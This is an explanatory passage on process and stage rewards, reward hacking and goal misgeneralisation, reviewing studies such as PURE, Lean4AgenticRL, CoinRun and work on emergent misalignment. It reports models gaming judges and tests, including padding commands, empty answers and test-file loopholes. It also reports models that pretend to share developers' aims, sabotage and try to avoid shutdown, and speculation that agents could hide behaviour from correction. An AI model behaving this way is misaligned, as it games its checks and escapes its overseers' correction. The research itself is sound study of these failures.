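Ma and colleagues could check a citation with a simple rule, but checking a step in a mathematical argument usually requires a *process reward model*, a network trained to estimate whether each step is correct. Training one is expensive because either people must judge individual steps, or software must complete the solution many times from each step and count the correct answers.

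When step rewards are added up, their sign affects how many steps the model writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common scheme in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This is never above zero, so extra steps lower the total. A one-step guess with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, which is higher than the −1.05 for ten careful steps with a probability of 0.9 each. If good steps earn positive rewards instead, the model can raise its total by adding easy steps.

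DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the R1 project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also leads to reward hacking, and preventing this requires repeated retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* also cites reward hacking as an objection to learned outcome rewards for reasoning. DeepSeek used learned rewards for general requests, where no rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to hacking.

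### Crediting a chain by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that process rewards fail mainly because each step's return adds up its own score and all later ones. Their method, PURE, credits a chain of reasoning by its weakest step instead. Here is how the two rules treat a wrong solution with illustrative scores and no discounting:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the weakest step |
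|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| 2. Planning | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3. Planning | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4. Correct calculation | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 5. Mistake | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 6. Conclusion from the mistake | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Summing the step scores encourages planning and discourages calculation, even when the calculation is correct. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in a real training example and say it teaches the model to write plans without solving the problem. The weakest-step rule discourages every step up to and including the mistake and ignores the steps after it. In practice, PURE uses a smoother version of this rule that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

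The rule also stops a model from earning more by adding steps. Ten planning steps would earn 8 if their scores were summed, but only 0.8 if the weakest step sets the reward. However, a model can still gain by leaving out the difficult part, because an answer that stops after the planning earns 0.8 and the full attempt earns −0.5.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules by training Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model collapsed at step 25. By step 80 its average accuracy on five tests had fallen to around 30 per cent, below the 39.5 per cent it had before training. With the weakest-step rule, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, but around step 270 the process reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write text such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward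 model gave these answers high scores, even though no solution followed, because it scores each step without using any later text.

This kind of hacking appeared in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. Adding an outcome reward for a random tenth of the problems largely prevented it. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Process rewards | Process rewards, plus outcome reward on a tenth of problems |
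|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

On one of the tests, training with process rewards also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30 per cent as many steps. But Cheng and colleagues took these scores from the best version saved during each run, so the scores don't reflect any later collapse. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed reward's lead comes almost entirely from one small test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods scored 60. The three methods averaged between 45.3 and 46.0 on the remaining four tests. For the other two models, the mixed reward still leads by more than two points without AMC23.

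An outcome reward doesn't prevent every collapse. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker still accepted as correct, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their test for repetition missed.

Later work with the same weakest-step rule gives mixed results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a process reward model trained without labelled steps to a standard one. With the unlabelled reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 4 points higher on average across three tests than with an outcome reward. With the standard one, the same model collapsed after several hundred updates, and the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed in fewer than 50. Both reward models led to hacking on Qwen2.5-7B. For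 runs that ended in hacking, the paper reports scores from the last model saved before the hacking began, so these scores show what training can achieve if someone stops it in time.

### Stage bonuses in Lean4AgenticRL

Agents that repair software can work for over a hundred steps before a test shows whether they have succeeded. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for intermediate stages. The agent first explores the problem and writes a plan, with stages such as reproducing a fault, fixing it and checking the repair. A separate language model translates the plan into Lean 4, a programming language for writing and checking formal proofs, and states what must be true at the end of each stage. After the agent carries out the plan, language models assign its steps to the stages. Code checks the conditions it can, and a language model judges the rest.

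Each step then receives a reward made up of three parts:

- The outcome is 1 if the run succeeds and −1 if it fails.
- The stage verdict is 1 or −1, with a weight of 0.5 after a success and 0.2 after a failure.
- A tool-call rule can lower the reward for a useless command, but it can never raise it.

Without the tool-call rule, the rewards are:

| | Stage passed | Stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
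| Run fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A step from a successful run therefore always ranks above a step from a failed one, however well the failed run did on its stages. The algorithm compares each step with steps from the same stage in other runs rather than adding these rewards up over a run, so an agent can't collect more by repeating a stage. A one-time bonus has a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues use the stage bonuses and tool-call penalties only in groups where no run succeeds or at least 75 per cent do. In other groups, they use the outcome alone. If all 32 runs in a group fail, the agent learns nothing from an outcome reward, since every run has a reward of −1 and an advantage of zero, but the stage verdicts still distinguish the runs.

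### What happens to the small weight when every run fails

The weight of 0.2 is meant to keep the stage bonus small, but it has no effect in groups where every run fails. Suppose half of the steps being compared come from runs that passed the stage. Their rewards are −0.8 and −1.2, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The advantages are

stage passed: (−0.8 + 1)/0.2 = 1

stage failed: (−1.2 + 1)/0.2 = −1

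With a weight of 0.02, the rewards would be −0.98 and −1.02 and the standard deviation 0.02, so the advantages would again be 1 and −1. An outcome reward produces the same advantages when half of the runs succeed, so passing a stage on a task that no run solves counts as much as solving a task that half of the runs solve. If only a quarter of the steps come from runs that passed the stage, their advantage rises to 1.73.

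This makes the bonus useful on hard tasks, because the agent would learn little from a signal that stayed small. But it also means the designer can't make a faulty bonus harmless by giving it a small weight. The agent learns from the stage verdict at full strength on the tasks where it has no successful run to show whether the verdict rewarded the right behavior.

Without division by the standard deviation, the weight would keep its effect, and passing a stage in a failed run would raise the advantage by 0.4, compared with 2 for a success under the outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues used a method of this kind in their main experiments, which only subtracts the average reward of the other runs.

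### Penalties for useless commands

Wang and colleagues point out that the agent could mislead the language model that judges the stages. For example, a stage may require repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

The tool-call rules target this kind of padding. They penalise a command on its third consecutive repetition, a command rerun within a stage when nothing has changed, commands that only wait or print fixed text, and steps in the middle of a run that take no action. A penalised step gets at most −1, even if the run succeeds. Like the penalties for the simulated skeleton, these rules contain no bonus for the agent to collect.

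Wang and colleagues tested the penalties by training Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, for 30 updates with and without them. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a standard test of 500 real software faults, the model repaired 44.0 per cent before training, 49.4 per cent after training without the penalties and 56.0 per cent after training with them. The model trained without the penalties repeated commands 66.8 per cent more often than before training and made 18.7 per cent more tool calls than the model trained with them, which almost stopped repeating commands.

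The penalties are weakest on tasks where every run fails. If half of the steps are in passed stages, a penalised step in one of those stages gets −1, which is the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If only a quarter of the steps are in passed stages, the average is about −1.1, and the penalised step has a positive advantage of about 0.58. When every run succeeds and half of the steps are in passed stages, an occasional penalised step has an advantage of about −4. The model probably learns to stop padding mainly from tasks it can already solve, and then applies this to the others.

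A list of rules covers only the tricks its designers have thought of, so the main protection against new ones is an accurate judge. Wang and colleagues had another language model check the annotations of 1,200 training runs. That model disagreed with 4.84 per cent of the 5,912 stage verdicts, and the researchers found one mistake in a sample of 180 of its checks. But an average error rate gives limited reassurance, because an agent trained on the verdicts can learn to produce the cases that the judge gets wrong. The experiment without penalties shows how quickly this can happen.

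A stage verdict can also be accurate about the plan when the plan is incomplete. In one task, the agent has to write a list of text-replacement rules that generates every legal chess move for White. Wang and colleagues followed a model with 27 billion parameters through training:

| Training step | Stages passed | Final tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| 40 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
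| 80 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 120 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

The outcome stayed at −1 for the first three versions, while the stage verdicts showed progress. At step 80, the judge passed both the stage for implementing the moves and the final check, although the rules still allowed castling out of check, which is illegal in chess. The agent's plan had required only an empty path and the right to castle. An agent that writes its own stages might also learn to make them easy. Wang and colleagues limit this incentive by training the planning part of each run only on the outcome.

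### Comparing process rewards with outcome rewards

The full training runs lasted 160 updates for the 9-billion-parameter model and 120 for the larger one, Qwen-3.8-27B. Besides repairing software, Wang and colleagues tested the models on two versions of TerminalBench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent has to complete by typing commands. The results are success rates in per cent:

| Test | 9B, before | 9B, after | 27B, before | 27B, after |
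|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 44.0 | 64.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 16.1 | 29.5 | 69.6 | 77.3 |

Any reinforcement learning on similar tasks might have produced some of this improvement. A more useful comparison is with GRPO on outcome rewards alone, which Wang and colleagues ran in shorter experiments with the smaller model. On software repair, the outcome-only model improved for 15 updates but fell back to near its starting level by update 20, while the model with stage rewards kept improving through all 30. The model with stage rewards passed the best outcome-only result within 10 updates on software repair and within 30 on terminal tasks.

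Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome-only training became unstable because it rewarded bad steps in successful runs. But they show only one training curve per method for each kind of task, so chance may explain part of the difference. They also report no run with the outcome reward and the penalties but no stage bonuses. Such a run could show how much of the improvement comes from the bonuses and how much from penalizing wasted commands.

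The main argument for using outcome rewards alone is that they have worked at a large scale. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and improved greatly without any judgement of its intermediate reasoning. DeepSeek deliberately left the content of that reasoning unconstrained because it thought human ideas about how to reason might keep the model from finding better ones. Sutton and Barto warned against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces for a similar reason. Checking only the outcome also gives the model fewer ways to earn reward without solving the problem. However, R1-Zero's success doesn't show that its written reasoning was sound.

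The argument for process rewards is strongest when outcomes give little information, such as when nearly every run fails or when a single result is the only feedback on a hundred steps. The steps also need to be easy to check. Code can reliably detect a repeated command, but not whether a paragraph of reasoning is sound. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier work which found that process reward models often respond to superficial consistency and fail to detect whether one step supports the next.

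Designers can also combine the two, and the mixed reward did best for all three of Cheng and colleagues' models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that combined rewards are hard to balance and can give conflicting signals. The controlled comparisons so far cover models with up to 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, for 40 updates. Its success rate on TerminalBench 2.1 rose from 67.3 to 72.9 per cent, but they didn't train a second copy on the outcome alone for comparison.

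## What agents learn to pursue beyond the training setting

A designer may remove a bonus once the agent has learned the task, or move the trained agent to levels unlike those it trained on. Whether the agent still pursues the sub-skill then depends on what it learned from the bonus, and the reward code alone doesn't determine that.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, distinguishes two faults that can produce the same behaviour. In reward hacking, the reward function itself is wrong, as with the boat that circled in the lagoon. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward function is right but the agent has learned to pursue something else. Byrnes considers agents that choose between plans using a learned *value function*, which estimates how much reward each plan will bring. Training moves this estimate towards the real reward only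 in situations the agent has met. In a new situation the estimate may be wrong, and the agent acts on it before any reward arrives to correct it.

Byrnes's clearest example is the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but they act on a learned estimate that taking it is a bad plan. Some people already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their learned values.

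A bonus for a sub-skill, such as collecting keys, can go wrong in two ways. If the code still gives 0.5 for every key, an agent that collects useless keys is hacking the reward. If the agent keeps collecting them after the designer has deleted the bonus, the problem is what it learned in training.

### After the designer deletes the bonus

Suppose a Q-learning agent in the level with the key, the gap and the door has learned to hop back and forth, with a jump bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. The designer then deletes the bonus.

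Learning has often stopped by the time people use a system. If it has, the agent keeps jumping forever, because its table still gives jumping a value of 10.26. The table doesn't record that this value came from a bonus that no longer exists.

If learning continues with a step size of 0.1, the values for hopping shrink by about half a per cent with each round trip. An agent that has already learned the way to the door values turning back at 9.74 and walking on at 9.03. After about 20 round trips, the value of turning back falls below 9.03 and the agent heads for the door. An agent that has never reached the door values walking on at 0. Its values for hopping halve about every 130 round trips but stay above 0, so it keeps hopping for no reward until random exploration takes it to the door.

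Byrnes makes a similar prediction about learned dislikes in *Reward Function Design*. Suppose a reward function penalises seeing a big spider but not knowing that one is nearby. The two situations are similar, so the learner avoids both at first. But no penalty ever follows when the spider is out of sight, so the learner eventually learns the difference and stops avoiding spiders it can't see. By the same reasoning, further training without the jump bonus should gradually remove the habit, as long as the agent tries the alternatives.

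A table has a separate entry for each state and holds no useful estimate for a state the agent has never visited. A neural network applies what it learned to new states, so its behaviour there is much harder to predict.

### Keys and chests

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what trained agents pursued in altered versions of their games. They say an agent has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents the goal explicitly.

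In one game, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks over, and if it reaches a chest with a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens but not for collecting keys. Koch and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

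The training mazes had a chest for every key, so collecting all the keys was a good strategy. In the test mazes, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. The game also displayed the collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures, leaving chests unopened.

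Koch and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't count the surplus keys, so their account doesn't show how strong the tendency was. The penalty for detours was also small, since with a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour lowers the present value of the next chest by only about 5 per cent.

The keys carried no bonus, so an agent can learn to pursue a means without being rewarded for it. In the failure that Marklund and colleagues analyse, the reward itself gives credit for the means, but the resulting behaviour can look the same. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and describe the learned goal as a reward function that rewards each key and each chest. A task reward with a key bonus has the same formula, although they never trained an agent on it.

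An agent trained with a real key bonus would have had an extra reason to collect keys, so it might collect even more of the useless ones. Neither group tested this. A test would train one set of agents with the bonus and another without it, then place both in mazes with surplus keys and no bonus.

Koch and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble from rewarding sub-skills in general. They say an agent is more likely to learn a substitute for the true goal when the substitute is simpler, brings feedback more often, or is easier to predict. Designers choose which sub-skills to reward for much the same properties.

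### The coin and the wall

In another game, CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right end of the level. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agent dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally used that skill to run to the end of the level and ignored the coin it had been rewarded for reaching.

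PPO trains two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates value. In a later version of the paper, the researchers checked whether both had learned the same thing. The critic gave much higher values to images from the end of the level than to images from elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor that had learned to value the wall, as the critic had, would have stopped there or come back, but this one had learned to move right.

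This result limits how directly Byrnes's account applies to existing agents. The account describes agents that use the value function while planning. In PPO, the critic helps train the actor, but the actor doesn't use it to choose actions. So even if an agent's value function no longer reflects an old bonus, its policy may still produce the behaviour it learned from that bonus.

### How much variety prevents it

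An agent can't learn to tell the coin from the end of the level if the two always coincide. Koch and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels, and found that agents skipped the coin less often as this share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the original experiment with the same result. It also reports that when the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level.

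Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of unusual mazes used to train agents in the game keys and chests, where each chest gave a reward of 1. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, as did all the test mazes. With ordinary training on a random mix, agents wasted time on surplus keys in the test mazes until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had surplus keys. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, and about 1 per cent in a game where the cheese is usually on a dish.

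They also prove that training may not rule out a wrong goal if only a small share of the levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose the highest possible return in any level is 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in 1 per cent of the training levels. An agent that earns nothing in those levels and does perfectly in the others loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on what the network tends to learn first.

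To address this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, which here means the return that the agent forgoes in each level. Software looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. If the agent wastes time on surplus keys, mazes with many keys have high regret, so the agent sees more of them. They prove that in the ideal case, where the software always finds the levels with the highest regret and training minimises the regret there, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of levels.

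Success depended on how accurately the software estimated regret. When it solved each maze exactly, the most advanced method avoided the failure in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was of the unusual kind. When it had to use the agent's highest return so far as an estimate of the best possible return, the same method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent rarely opens many chests by chance in a maze with only three, so the software underestimated the best possible return there and favoured the wrong mazes.

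The method also depends on the reward being right in the unusual levels. If the designer included a key bonus when calculating regret, a maze where the agent left useless keys uncollected would have higher regret. Training would then teach the agent to collect them.

### Whether the agent comes to seek reward

Researchers disagree about what long training on a flawed reward produces. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that continued learning tends to fit an agent's motivations to the reward function too well, so the agent exploits the function's errors. Designers could stop updating the motivations at some point, but Byrnes thinks the simplest way to do this, setting their learning rate to zero, is too crude. He adds that stopping early creates other problems, because the agent's motivations then depend on the path its training happened to take and on how it extends them to new situations.

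AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people should not assume a trained agent wants reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up keys may come to pursue keys, or may turn towards them out of habit, without representing the reward.

The two accounts can predict different behaviour from the same bonus. Suppose the code for a key bonus has an error, so that an agent can drop a key, pick it up again and receive the bonus a second time. An agent that explores a lot will eventually do this by accident, and the bonus will make it do so more often. Both accounts predict this exploit. But a more capable agent might foresee the trick without ever having tried it. If it wants reward, it will drop the key, but if it wants to get keys to chests, it has no reason to and may even avoid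 the trick, like the people who refuse the drug. The drug example is Byrnes's own, so he and Turner agree that learned aims can differ from reward. They disagree more about the effect of further training, which Byrnes thinks tends to remove that difference.

The experiments with small agents mostly fit Turner's description. Çağatan and Zhao's trained models kept to the loop that had worked in their own attempts, although full laps earned slightly more. The keys-and-chests agent also did what had worked in training. Neither result contradicts Byrnes, because he is mainly concerned with future agents that can plan and invent new strategies.

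For the same reason, Byrnes doubts that designers will always be able to repair a bonus by trial and error. He accepts that this works well today, but argues that an agent that plans well enough could anticipate the correction and hide the behaviour that would prompt it. His argument is about future systems, and no experiment with sub-skill bonuses tests it.

### Why evolution might reward play

An agent that pursues a means for its own sake isn't always worse off. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), compare a designer's choice of reward to evolution. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but an animal can't learn from that result during its life. It gets rewards for food and for activities such as play, which may have no immediate use.

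To test the idea, they had a computer try out many reward functions on simulated agents. It let agents learn from each one over a lifetime and measured their *fitness*, a separate score for how well they fed themselves. In one simulation, the agents lived in a small grid with two boxes they could open. In one version, food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of an agent's life. The reward functions that led to the highest fitness also rewarded opening boxes. This made agents open empty boxes during the first half, which did nothing for their fitness, but they already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

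They also introduced the Hungry Thirsty grid that Booth and colleagues later used. Fitness there depends only on hunger, but the best reward functions also depended on thirst.

This predicts that an agent with limited time to learn may do better at a task if it also gets a reward for a sub-skill. It also predicts that the agent will practise the sub-skill when it has no use, such as collecting keys in a maze without chests if the key bonus still applies. The simulation can't show whether such a bonus is safe in an unfamiliar setting, because the computer chose the reward functions by how well they worked in environments of the same kind, including the change halfway through the agent's life. An agent that opens boxes would do badly in a world where some of them held traps, unless the search had included such a world.

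### Taking the reward away from a model that cheats

The experiment closest to deleting a bonus used faulty tests for computer programs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests each program passed. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that registers as equal to any answer, exit before the tests finished, or add a file that changes how the tests run. The researchers used a complete set of tests to check whether each program solved the problem, and counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the faulty tests but fewer than 10 per cent of the complete ones.

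In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the hacking rate stayed above 25 per cent from about step 164 and later levelled off near 65 per cent. At about step 180, when 40 per cent of programs were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies on different rewards, without telling them about the change.

| Reward after step 180 | What happened to hacking |
|---|---|
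| Faulty tests with two of the three loopholes closed | 85 to 91 per cent of hacks used the loophole that was still open |
| Complete tests | Fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, then to 3 per cent |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the faulty tests again | Returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps |
| Random numbers | Fell to between 4 and 7 per cent |

The hacking faded quickly when it stopped bringing reward, but it came back about seven times as fast as it had first developed. The model's knowledge of the loopholes persisted. Beigi and colleagues regularly showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Before the switch to complete tests, the model gave strong answers to all three questions for about 74 per cent of these programs. After training on the complete tests, the figure was still about 73 per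 cent. With random rewards, the figure fell back towards 15 per cent, its level before the model learned to hack.

Explaining a loophole is different from wanting to use it, though. A programmer who has learned how to cheat a test still knows how after deciding to stop. The quick return may also be partly due to other things the model learned in its first 180 steps. The switch to the remaining loophole doesn't settle the disagreement between Byrnes and Turner either. A reward-seeking model would look for another loophole, but GRPO would also strengthen any loophole the model already used occasionally.

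Behaviour learned from a sub-skill bonus may fade more slowly after the bonus is deleted than hacking did here. The complete tests stopped rewarding hacks and gave honest programs in the same group a higher reward, so training favoured the honest programs. Deleting the jump bonus has the same effect only if the agent sometimes reaches the door.

### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

Researchers have tested in several studies whether learning to exploit a reward changes how a language model behaves elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues tested their saved models on questions unrelated to programming and measured how often the answers were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. Models that did better on the questions about cheating programs also tended to give more misaligned answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Misalignment began to rise about 45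 steps after the ability to explain loopholes did. But both increased over the same training run, so the correlation and the time lag don't prove that one caused the other.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate more than a thousand examples of exploiting poorly designed scoring rules on harmless tasks, such as writing short poems. The models went on to exploit scoring rules in new tasks. In tests, GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down. Because the models learned from examples rather than rewards, the study shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not whether a reward would have taught it to.

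Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to hack and also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

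That last result suggests that the spread depends on what the model already associates with the behaviour. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text in which people who cheat on tests also lie and cause harm, so training it to cheat may strengthen those other behaviours too. An agent that starts from random parameters and learns to hop over a gap has no such associations. Its training also includes no rule against hopping, since the bonus is for jumping and the agent does jump.

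The findings probably matter more for bonuses in language-model training, but they don't apply equally to all of them. Putting reasoning between the right markers for a format reward deceives no one, but a model that repeats the same test to satisfy a judge, or cites search results it hasn't used, as in tool-call hacking, is closer to the cheating in these studies. But all three studies used loopholes in how the whole task was measured, so it remains untested whether faking a single step for a small bonus has the same effect.
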